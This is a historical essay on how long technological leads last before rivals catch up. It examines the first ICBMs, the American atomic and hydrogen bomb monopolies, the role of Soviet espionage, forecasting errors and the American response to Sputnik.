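# How long technological leads last before rivals catch up

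## What counts as a technological lead, and when has a rival caught up?

An actor, usually a country or a company, has a technological lead when it has a capability that its rivals lack or have only in a worse form. The United States held such a lead in atomic weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The Soviet Union took the lead in spaceflight in October 1957, when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Other leads have lasted decades. Historians of technology, economists who study imitation and scholars of military power have tried to explain why some leads last longer than others. Governments and companies now want to know how long a lead would last in frontier AI, meaning the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date.

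The length of a technological lead, or catch-up lag, is the time between the first actor gaining a capability and the second gaining it, measured at the same milestone for both. The historian's decision about what counts as gaining the capability can change the length of the lag and even which actor came first.

### Where a lead ends

The earliest plausible end of a lead is the rival's demonstration, its first successful test or flight, which proves that its engineers can make the technology work once. Fielding, the first operational use or the first deployment in military units, takes a different kind of effort, and a country can fly a missile long before it has built any of the ground facilities needed to field it. *The ICBM turns 60*, by the US Air Force historian Troy Hallsell, describes what the first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, needed on the ground: a two-storey concrete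 building for the launch crew, a second building from which operators sent course corrections to the missile in flight, and a power plant with three large diesel generators.

Parity, the point at which the follower matches the leader in quality or numbers, comes later still, and some followers never reach it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) contrasts Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, with present-day China, which has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. China has long had jet fighters, so by 2019 it had caught up if the test is possession but not if the test is parity.

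A rival can also end a lead by neutralisation, which means finding a countermeasure rather than copying the technology. The American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet territory from a height that Soviet defences could not at first reach, but on 1 May 1960 a Soviet S-75 anti-aircraft missile shot one down. The Soviet Union did this without a U-2 of its own. The United States still had other means of reconnaissance, and that August a Corona satellite returned a capsule from orbit. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread allows for such responses. According to Al Jundi's summary of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state that faces a rival's innovation can adopt it, offset or counter it, form alliances, or move towards neutrality. Only adoption produces a second possessor, so a historian who looks only for second possessors will miss the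 leads that ended in other ways.

### Where the clock starts

The usual starting point for a lead is the leader's first test. That date works well for measuring how long the leader was alone, but less well for measuring how fast a rival can respond, because a rival responds to what it knows. The first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead from one continent to another, was the R-7. It flew successfully on 21 August 1957, and the Soviet news agency TASS announced the flight on 27 August. But Soviet media had so little credibility that few Americans, even among the experts, saw the significance, according to *Exploration and annihilation* in The Space Review. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, traces the alarm in Washington to the announcement and the two Sputnik launches that followed it. American knowledge of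 the Soviet capability therefore begins on 27 August if hearing the claim is enough, or on 4 October, the date of the first Sputnik, if Americans also had to believe it. Espionage can move the starting point to before the leader's first test.

A third option is to measure from the start of the rival's own programme, which shows how long the work takes. The ICBM then no longer fits the picture of a leader and a follower, because the United States flew second but began first. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet and Russian rocketry, lists a first American study project for a long-range missile in April 1946, its cancellation in 1947 as "not promising", and a contract for the Atlas in January 1951. The Soviet government approved preliminary studies of the R-7 only in February 1953 and its development in May 1954. American spending on ICBM research and development also climbed steeply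 before any Soviet success, from $161 million in 1955 to $1.3 billion in 1957, according to Hallsell. Sputnik made the Americans hurry, but they had not started the Atlas in response to the R-7. The gap between the two missiles therefore measures how far apart two concurrent programmes finished, and it is weak evidence on how long imitation takes.

### The intercontinental missile as a worked example

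The first Soviet attempt, on 15 May 1957, and the first American one, on 11 June, both failed. The R-7 first reached the target region on its fourth launch, on 21 August, according to *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, from Russia's Presidential Library. The Atlas first flew successfully on 17 December 1957, but it did not fly its full range until 28 November 1958, when one travelled more than 6,300 statute miles (about 10,100 kilometres) across the South Atlantic.

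The American lag is just under four months if "success" means any good flight, and just over fifteen if it means a flight over full range. Even the longer figure is debatable. The August flight covered about 6,000 kilometres, while the Soviet order of 1953 had asked for a range of 7,000 to 8,000, so by a strict standard the R-7 arguably did not fly its full range that day. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adds that on the early flights the nose cone struck the body of the missile after separating and broke up on re-entry, a serious failing in a weapon. SpaceDaily therefore counts the launch of 29 March 1958, when the warhead section arrived intact, as the first fully successful one. The Atlas made its full-range flight eight months later.

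The order reverses when the lead is measured by fielding, with the United States ahead by one to five months. The US Air Force accepted the Atlas on 1 September 1959, and the head of Strategic Air Command declared it operational about a week later, according to FAS's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*. Hallsell says the missile went on alert in California on 31 October. The National Park Service gives the same date for the deployment of a squadron with three missiles, after three consecutive test failures that spring. FAS dates the first Soviet launch complexes on alert to December 1959 and the start of Soviet deployment to 20 January 1960.

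By contrast, *ICBM Development*, a table from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the first American ICBM deployment to 1959 and the first Soviet one to 1964, an American lead of five years.

| Milestone | Soviet Union | United States | Who was first, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch attempt (both failed) | 15 May 1957 | 11 June 1957 | Soviet Union, 27 days |
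| First successful flight | 21 August 1957 | 17 December 1957 | Soviet Union, 4 months |
| First full-range flight, as usually counted | 21 August 1957 | 28 November 1958 | Soviet Union, 15 months |
| First missiles on alert | December 1959 | 31 October 1959 | United States, 1 to 2 months |
| Formal entry into service | 20 January 1960 | 1 September 1959 | United States, under 5 months |
| First deployment according to NTI | 1964 | 1959 | United States, 5 years |

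NTI's date of 1964 is hard to defend. Parkinson and Potter give the CIA's later count of Soviet ICBM launchers, which was 4 in mid-1960 and 91 in mid-1963. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a second Soviet ICBM, the R-16, entered service in October 1961. NTI marks its data as preliminary and gives no reason for the date. It also uses different milestones for the two countries without saying so. One column gives the years from the start of each country's missile programme, 1945 in both cases, to its "acquisition" of an ICBM. The Soviet figure of 12 years runs to the 1957 test, while the American figure of 15 runs past the first tests to deployment in 1959 or just after. Comparing them would suggest that the Soviet Union was three years quicker. Measured to fielding in both cases, with the FAS date for the R-7, the Soviet Union took 15 years and the United States 14.

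The same mistake is easy to make by hand. Treating the 26 months from the R-7's flight in August 1957 to the Atlas's first alert in October 1959 as a Soviet lead compares one side's demonstration with the other side's fielding, and the Soviet Union had no lead in fielding.

If the capability is defined more narrowly, as a missile that can stand ready for years and launch within minutes, the relevant milestone is the first solid-fuel ICBM, and the answer changes again. The earlier R-7 and Atlas burned liquid propellants that were awkward to handle, and FAS estimates that the R-7 needed about ten hours to prepare for launch in its normal state of readiness. NTI's *Solid Missile Development* dates the first deployment of solid-fuel missiles to 1963 for the United States and 1972 for the Soviet Union, a gap of nine years. RussianSpaceWeb dates the American Minuteman to October 1962 and the Soviet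 RT-2 to December 1968, a gap of about six years. By either source, the American lead in solid-fuel missiles was several times longer than any lead, on either side, in the first generation.

The length of a lead also depends on which rival is chosen. By NTI's dates, China first tested an ICBM in 1971 and deployed one in 1981, so a Soviet or American planner who worried about China would have measured the lead in decades. The definition of the catch-up lag avoids this choice by stopping at the second possessor, whoever that is. The drawback is that a leader with one strong competitor and ten weak ones gets the same short lag as a leader with eleven strong ones.

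### What a follower has to know

A rival that wants the capability for itself must learn several kinds of things. Feasibility knowledge is knowing that something can be done. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, observes that newcomers to nuclear weapons already know that a bomb is possible, which the Manhattan Project had to find out. Path knowledge is knowing which route works. After the Minuteman, for example, any missile designer knew that solid fuel was a practical way to build an ICBM.

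Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere often failed until they hired someone who had worked at Berkeley. He adds that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit forever, because manufacturers can build much of the skill into equipment that others then buy.

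A follower's own earlier research builds its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) coined the term in *Absorptive Capacity* for a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows about related matters. The idea also applies to states. By 1957 the United States had done years of its own missile work, so American engineers could make sense of what the Soviet flights revealed. A country without rocket engineers could have done little with the same news.

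### Cases that resist averaging

To predict how long a new lead will last, forecasters look at past leads. The past cases a forecaster judges similar are the reference class, and the frequency or typical value among them is the base rate, such as the share of past leads that ended within five years. As discussed above, the ICBM lead can be recorded as four months, fifteen months or five years, and some leads can't be reduced to a single number.

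A lead is censored if no rival has caught up yet, because observers know only that the lag exceeds the time elapsed so far. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Suppose three leads lasted 1, 4 and 6 years, and two others are still standing after 5 and 15. Dropping the two open cases gives a mean of 3.7 years, which is too low because leads that last longer are more likely to still be open. Treating 5 and 15 as finished lags gives 6.2 years, which is also too low because both leads will last longer than that.

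The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* traces to a paper on estimation from incomplete observations. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, each case counts for as long as the event is known not to have happened. At each catch-up, the analyst multiplies the share of leads that have not ended by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of leads under observation just before that moment and *d* is the number that end at it. In the example, the share falls to 4/5 at year 1 and 3/5 at year 4. The lead that is 5 years old then drops out of the count, so two remain under observation, and the share falls to 3/10 at year 6. The median lead, the point by which half have ended, is 6 years, but the mean remains unknown until the last lead ends.

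When two actors reach a milestone together, neither leads, so the lag of zero gives no information about how fast followers move, yet it lowers any average that includes it. A lag of zero may also be an artefact of coarse dates. NTI records the first Soviet ICBM test as 1957 and the American tests as 1957 to 1959, so from those entries alone the lag could be anywhere from zero to two years. A small error in either date can then change who was first, as happened with the ICBM at fielding. An analyst who treats the Soviet Union as the leader throughout then has to enter a negative lag.

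Cases in which the rival never tried to catch up are even harder to classify. The Manhattan Project's leaders thought they were racing Germany, but Dennis points out that the Germans had decided against a comparable project around the time Roosevelt first approved the American one, in October 1941, and that "only one party was actually running." More recently, the reconnaissance strike complex, the combination of sensors and precision weapons that the United States used successfully in the 1991 Gulf War, was slow to spread to other states. Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *To compete or strategically retreat*, attribute this partly to the threats that states face from one another, which makes it partly a matter of motive.

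The Kaplan–Meier method cannot correct for a lead that no rival contested, because it assumes that surviving leads face the same pressures as those that have ended. Entering such a lead as "more than thirty years" implies that the technology was hard to match, although nobody tried. Leaving it out biases the set towards technologies that rivals wanted badly. It is better to record next to each lag whether any rival was working on the same thing, and with how much money.

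## How long did the monopolies on the atomic and hydrogen bombs last?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months, from the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. This lag is easier to measure than the one between the first intercontinental missiles, because each date marks a first test explosion and the Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one. The length of the lag is harder to explain, because the Soviet Union was building an industry, searching for uranium and reading stolen documents at the same time.

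An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb adds fusion, the joining of light ones. The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted either 9 months or 37, depending on which test counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

### The Soviet project before Hiroshima

The Soviet Union had physicists who could work on a bomb before it had any intelligence about one. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet project, describes a strong community of physicists that grew up in the 1920s and 1930s, much of it around one institute in Leningrad. Two of its members, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, published papers on nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. By the time Germany invaded in June 1941, they had concluded that a bomb would need kilograms of material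 rather than tons. Two refugee physicists in Britain had reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to check that conclusion, and in July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible within a few years. A Soviet agent in London passed the finding to Moscow that autumn, but Moscow did not act on it. German armies were advancing on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the material was a plant. Stalin ordered an exploratory project only on 28 September 1942, after further reports arrived by another route. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the project's staff in 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

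The Soviet project was still small when the Americans had almost finished theirs. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and Holloway puts the whole Soviet effort early that year at about 1,000 people or fewer. Soviet leaders already knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even on the eve of the Trinity test, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York account of Holloway's findings (1995). During the war the Soviet Union gained a leader for the project, a core of people who understood the physics, and a list of routes worth trying.

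### Four years of industry

The United States dropped its first atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense. The country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. Official Soviet figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved in the project in some way, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

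Uranium was the worst shortage. In August 1945, Holloway says, the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. Before the war uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so geologists had not looked for it very hard. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had also been buying up the available supply. According to the historian Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the trust that Groves set up with the British controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

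Some of the uranium for the early Soviet project came from defeated Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. American troops meanwhile removed a thousand tons from an area about to become part of the Soviet occupation zone. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains in that zone, and mines there and elsewhere in Eastern Europe supplied most of the early project's uranium.

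The next bottleneck was turning uranium into material for a bomb. A programme can separate out the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, or it can make plutonium in a reactor. The Soviet Union tried both, as the United States had. It produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so its first bomb had to use plutonium, and faults forced its engineers to shut down a reactor for a time. Kurchatov's first target for a bomb was 1947, but Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet it, and the date kept slipping. The test in August 1949 came about two years behind the Soviet schedule, though still early enough to shock Washington.

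The Soviet Union built its bomb no faster than the United States had. Gordin puts the Manhattan Project at three and a half years and notes that no country has built a bomb in less time since. The Soviet Union took four years from the August 1945 decree that began its crash programme, and almost seven from Stalin's first order. Soviet engineers knew throughout those four years that a bomb was possible, and for most of that time they had a description of one that had worked.

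### What espionage saved

Kurchatov noted in 1944 that the latest batch of documents he had reviewed from Soviet spies ran to about 3,000 pages, and Ord cites a later Soviet estimate of 10,000 pages in all. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the British project in 1941 and worked from August 1944 at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He supplied measurements of plutonium that Soviet physicists could not make, because they had no plutonium, and a detailed description of the bomb design that the Americans tested at Trinity and used at Nagasaki. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy this design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

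Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Burr (2009), in an introduction to the declassified American documents on the Soviet test, says "a year or two" and cites Holloway's book. Ord reports the same range and takes the argument for its upper end from the historian Richard Rhodes. In March 1943 Soviet spies reported that reactors could make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Rhodes reasons that without spies, the Soviet Union would have learned this in August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project.

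That argument probably credits the spies with too much. Their warning came 29 months early, but it could save the Soviet programme that much time only if the programme could act on it, and between 1943 and 1945 Kurchatov had a laboratory with a few dozen people and hardly any uranium. He could plan and train people, but he could not build a plutonium plant. The Smyth Report would also have given him the plutonium route a few days before Stalin's crash programme began. It did not explain how to make a plutonium bomb explode properly, which the spies had already told him.

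If a shortage of plutonium held up the test, the copied design saved less time than it seems to have. In that case Soviet designers could have worked on their own bomb while the reactors were running, and the American design mainly spared them the risk of a failure when the plutonium was ready. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of German uranium oxide saved a year on the first reactor. That is as much as the lower estimate for everything the spies sent, although a year saved on the reactor need not mean a year saved on the bomb.

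Kurchatov also could not tell most of his colleagues about the spies. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, he instead suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves. He acquired a reputation for remarkable intuition. The physicists repeated work that the Americans had already done, but this guarded against false information and left the Soviet Union with scientists who understood the bomb they had copied, an unusually clear example of absorptive capacity. Holloway thinks the same people could have built a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly.

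We can't know how long the atomic monopoly would have lasted without Soviet spies, and the record of what they passed on is still incomplete. In 2019, Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another Soviet source inside the Manhattan Project, Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*. At the time, they were still waiting for the American government to declassify files on what he had worked on.

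### What the Americans expected

Before they had a bomb, American officials were already estimating how long their monopoly would last. In the autumn of 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who oversaw wartime research for the government, wrote that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. Groves told a committee of senior officials in May 1945 that it would take twenty. Both figures appear in the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Later that year, the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* gave a minimum of "say four years" and a maximum of twenty.

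| Forecaster | When | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Autumn 1944 | Three or four years | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Groves | May 1945 | Twenty years | About 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | About 2 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | About 2 years too late |
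| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | 10 months and almost 4 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | Before the test | By January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| Kurchatov | His first target | 1947 | About 2 years too early |

The accuracy of Bush and Conant's forecast depends on when the count starts. If they meant three or four years from the first American bomb, which had not been built when they made the forecast, their range ended six weeks before the Soviet test. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. Forecasters rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, or which year they were counting from. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

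Gordin also found that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and that he had cornered the uranium, but his estimates still varied. In September 1945 he gave seven to ten years for a Soviet programme at a normal peacetime pace, and in November fifteen to twenty if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy. Physicists who had met their Soviet counterparts before the war thought them quite capable and guessed lower. Groves was right about the obstacles, since uranium, ruined industry and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project most. In Gordin's view, Groves failed to allow for Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to pay for a bomb regardless. The physicists came closer partly because they ignored real difficulties that Stalin overrode.

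The CIA wrongly assumed, based on prewar geological surveys, that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and its analysts held to this when contrary evidence arrived. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal useful for refining uranium. Total American production of the metal was three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that the shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they kept their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves even though it was too low to support that figure.

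Another document, in the National Security Archive, shows American analysts in 1949 handling a second warning in much the same way. They had evidence of a finished Soviet plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. They acknowledged that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any material to process in it. But they cited the plant as a reason for keeping mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

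One American calculation came very close. In June 1947 analysts supposed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage of a small first reactor and would proceed at the American pace. The Americans had needed 31 months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to Trinity, so the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet test. But the Soviet reactor had been running since December 1946, and the test came 32 months after it started. Steury argues that American experience was the wrong guide to the Soviet timetable, but for the time from first reactor to first test it was accurate to within a month. The analysts' mistakes were to start the count six months late and to treat the result as improbable. The close match may be luck, and the Soviet programme had plans of the American bomb.

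The United States learned from radioactive dust that its atomic monopoly had ended. An American weather plane collected the dust on 3 September 1949 while flying from Japan to Alaska, and further flights and laboratory work confirmed a nuclear explosion. Burr recounts that the CIA's analysts were so detached from this work that on 20 September, three weeks after the test, they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Three days later President Truman announced the explosion in his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, adding that the government had always taken this probability into account. The CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which was true of its earliest date but not of its most probable one.

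### Britain, France and China

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964. These tests came a little over 7, 14½ and 19 years after Trinity.

Britain is the most informative of the three cases because it had the least need of spies. Its scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, and Fuchs returned to work at Britain's nuclear research centre until his arrest in early 1950. Congress cut off Britain's access to American work in 1946, but Britain kept what its people had learned. It still tested its first bomb 37 months after the Soviet Union. The British government did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947, and it gave the project a far smaller share of the country's labour than the Soviet Union did.

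In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017), a US Air Force officer, names four factors that govern how long a military lead lasts: the political context, scientific and industrial capacity, the leading country's security, and how well a country works the technology into its strategy. If security had been the main factor, Britain would have beaten the Soviet Union to the bomb. Political will and industrial effort better explain the order.

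The later lags also include years in which the followers were not building a bomb. France committed itself only in the mid-1950s, so it spent about five of its 14½ years on the work. Chinese accounts date China's decision to January 1955, almost ten years before its test. China was also much poorer. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) describes a programme that had depended heavily on Soviet assistance, which fell sharply or stopped around mid-1960. China tested its bomb four years later.

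### Nine months or thirty-seven?

The United States set off the first large fusion explosion, code-named Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It yielded about ten megatons, equal to ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a device that also used fusion on 12 August 1953. The common claim that the Soviet Union caught up almost at once is based on this 9-month gap.

The 9-month figure compares an American two-stage test with the test of a simpler Soviet device. Mike was a two-stage weapon, in which an atomic bomb sets off a separate fusion charge. Designers can scale up such weapons almost without limit. The Soviet device of 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, a twenty-fifth as much as Mike, and Ord notes that it got most of its power from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage weapon on 22 November 1955, 37 months after the American one. If the milestone is instead any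 explosion in which fusion took place, the American date becomes that of a test in May 1951, and the lag to the 1953 Soviet test is 27 months.

The Soviet Union arguably had a short lead in usable hydrogen bombs, if single-stage weapons count. Mike was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it, whereas the Soviet device of 1953 was small enough to become a bomb. The United States did not test two-stage weapons that a bomber could carry until the spring of 1954.

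Either way, the United States began its crash programme less than four weeks before the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb to Beria in the summer of 1949, but he was occupied with the coming atomic test and did nothing. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with one. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them around 24 February. As with the missiles, the two programmes ran side by side, but here the Soviet one took about twice as long to reach a two-stage test, 69 months from Stalin's decision compared with 33 from Truman's.

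### Did the Soviet Union take the hydrogen bomb from the Americans?

In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an account of the fusion design that Los Alamos had been considering two years earlier. The Soviet leaders responded by setting up two groups, one under Zeldovich that saw the intelligence and one under the physicist Igor Tamm that did not. Tamm's student Andrei Sakharov, working in Tamm's group, came up with the idea behind the 1953 device, and Holloway knows of no evidence that spying played any part in it. No one ever got the design Fuchs described to work, so the intelligence may have delayed Zeldovich's group more than it helped.

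Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1990 that Fuchs could not have given away the secret of the two-stage weapon of 1955, because the Americans did not have it when he was at Los Alamos. They suggested that Soviet scientists had found it in the fallout from Mike, which carried traces of how the device had worked. Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov replied in the same journal in 1993 that Soviet analysis of fallout was not good enough at the time to reveal this.

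Holloway reads documents that came to light later as supporting Khariton and Smirnov. A memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, who became prime minister after Stalin's death in March 1953, shows that Soviet officials were not sure that Mike had been a fusion test, and it contains nothing about its yield. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and two others wrote to the party leadership for permission to test a "new principle". They said they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. The letter is good evidence because the four had little reason to hide a stolen idea from leaders who had relied on stolen ideas for a decade.

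By the spring of 1954, Soviet aircraft had begun collecting debris from American tests, and that spring they detected a series of very large explosions that were plainly fusion. Holloway thinks these tests set off the search that led Sakharov and Zeldovich to the two-stage design, which they tested about 21 months after the first test in the series. The American tests showed that a better weapon than the one then under development in Moscow was possible, but not how to build it.

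### From the first fission test to the first hydrogen bomb

Every country that has built a two-stage hydrogen bomb built an atomic bomb first, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. The time between the two varied by a factor of three across countries.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 87 months |
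| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 75 months |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 61 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102 months |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 32 months |

The intervals for Britain and China could be even shorter. Britain's would be 55 months if counted to May 1957, when it tested a two-stage device that worked but fell well short of its intended yield. China's would be 26 months if counted to December 1966, when it tested the two-stage principle at reduced power.

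The intervals shorten from the United States to the Soviet Union to Britain, as one would expect if each follower learned from those ahead. France does not fit this pattern. It began later than all three, with the same public knowledge that such weapons worked, but took the longest. The American figure is also a misleading measure of difficulty, because for the first 54 of its 87 months the United States had not decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and the government's scientific advisers opposed one.

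The intervals in the table mostly reflect when each country began to work on fusion. China started a theoretical group on the hydrogen bomb around the end of 1960, almost four years before its first atomic test, and ran the two programmes side by side. The 32 months between its first atomic and hydrogen bomb tests came at the end of more than six years of work on fusion. Soviet help does not explain the speed, since most of it had stopped before the group began.

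France's weapons laboratory spent the early 1960s on atomic bombs for the country's new bomber force. The hydrogen bomb became its main task only from about 1966, when President de Gaulle, who wanted a test before he left office, began to press for one. French physicists settled on a design that would work in 1967, the year China tested its own hydrogen bomb. France tested its first hydrogen bomb 14 months after China did, although it had tested an atomic bomb more than four and a half years before China.

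## Why could the United States answer Sputnik in four months?

The United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, 119 days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1. The Soviet Union had needed 49 months to match the American atomic bomb. The United States answered faster because its Army had owned a rocket almost able to reach orbit since 1956 but lacked permission to use it. This was a latent capability, one that a country has not yet produced but could produce quickly.

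### From Sputnik 1 to Explorer 1

Neil McElroy, who was about to become secretary of defense, was at an Army reception in Huntsville, Alabama, when news of Sputnik 1 broke on the evening of 4 October 1957. Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket team, told him, "We have the hardware on the shelf," and asked for sixty days to launch a satellite, according to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*. Von Braun's commander, General John Medaris, thought ninety days more realistic.

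The government already had a satellite project, the Navy's Vanguard. On 8 October President Eisenhower told the outgoing defense secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket as a backup, but the formal directive did not reach Huntsville until 8 November. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik 2, which was six times as heavy as the first and carried a dog. Medaris had already ordered his engineers to start work on a stored rocket just after Sputnik 1, and he planned to hide the cost if permission never came.

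On 6 December the Navy tried to launch the first complete Vanguard rocket, carrying a four-pound satellite. It rose about four feet, fell back and exploded in front of reporters. NASA's *Story of Explorer 1* counts this failure among the events that made the Defense Department turn to the Army, but the department had issued that directive four weeks earlier. The explosion made the Army's attempt more important to the public but did not bring it forward. On 20 November the Army had set its launch for 30 January, and it launched one day late.

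The 119 days consist of 35 days of waiting for a formal decision and 84 days of authorised work, slightly fewer than Medaris had asked for. In the summer of 1957, before Sputnik, he had written to the Army's head of research that his team could attempt a satellite launch on four months' notice.

### Why the Army had to wait

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. There were two leading proposals. The Army's Project Orbiter, which began in 1954, put three solid-fuel stages on top of the Redstone, a short-range missile already in testing. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed a new rocket, later named Vanguard, based on the Viking, which scientists used to study the upper atmosphere.

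The advisory committee that chose between the Navy and Army proposals was almost evenly split, according to NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*. Three members voted for the Navy and two for the Army, and two who said they were not missile experts sided with the majority. An eighth member was ill and reportedly said later that he would have backed the Army. The majority liked the Navy's instruments and radio tracking and thought its design had more room to grow. They also wanted to keep the satellite from interfering with weapons programmes. The two dissenters argued that the Army's Redstone rocket was more powerful and left fewer problems to solve. One of them, Clifford Furnas, later wrote that the committee would have liked to put the Navy's instruments on the Army's rocket but thought the two services would never cooperate.

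The Army appealed, saying that it could make a first orbital flight in January 1957, about when it thought the Soviet Union might be ready. The Navy's team promised a satellite in eighteen months. Its technical director, Milton Rosen, had estimated thirty months, but he accepted the shorter schedule because he was competing with an Army team that also promised eighteen. Vanguard first put a satellite into orbit on 17 March 1958, thirty months after the Defense Department officially approved the project.

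The Army kept its rocket by adapting the Orbiter design to test whether missile nose cones could survive re-entry into the atmosphere. The first of these test rockets, called the Jupiter-C, flew on 20 September 1956. It climbed to nearly 1,100 kilometres and travelled about 5,400 kilometres downrange, according to Siddiqi (2007), in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli*. It reached about 16,000 miles an hour, short of the roughly 18,000 a satellite needs to stay in orbit. A live fourth stage could have made up the difference, but the Army had filled that stage with sand. Time's *Reach for the Stars* describes Medaris ordering von Braun to check in person that the stage was not live.

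Medaris had reason to be careful. Four months earlier, the same advisory committee had refused to let the Army act as a backup because Vanguard was not in serious difficulty, and the Army had instructions not to make satellite plans with its missiles. When the nose-cone tests succeeded in August 1957, Medaris stopped them and stored the remaining rockets. According to *History*, an account of the Army's Jupiter missile programme, the Army launched Explorer 1 with essentially the same hardware it had in 1956.

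The government was also in no hurry. Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October 1957 that nobody had ever suggested a race to him, although advisers had mentioned the psychological advantage of launching first. Vanguard had no priority over military work, and its money came in instalments, sometimes months after the request. Its director told the Senate that with a higher priority, and the people and money to match, the United States would quite likely have been first.

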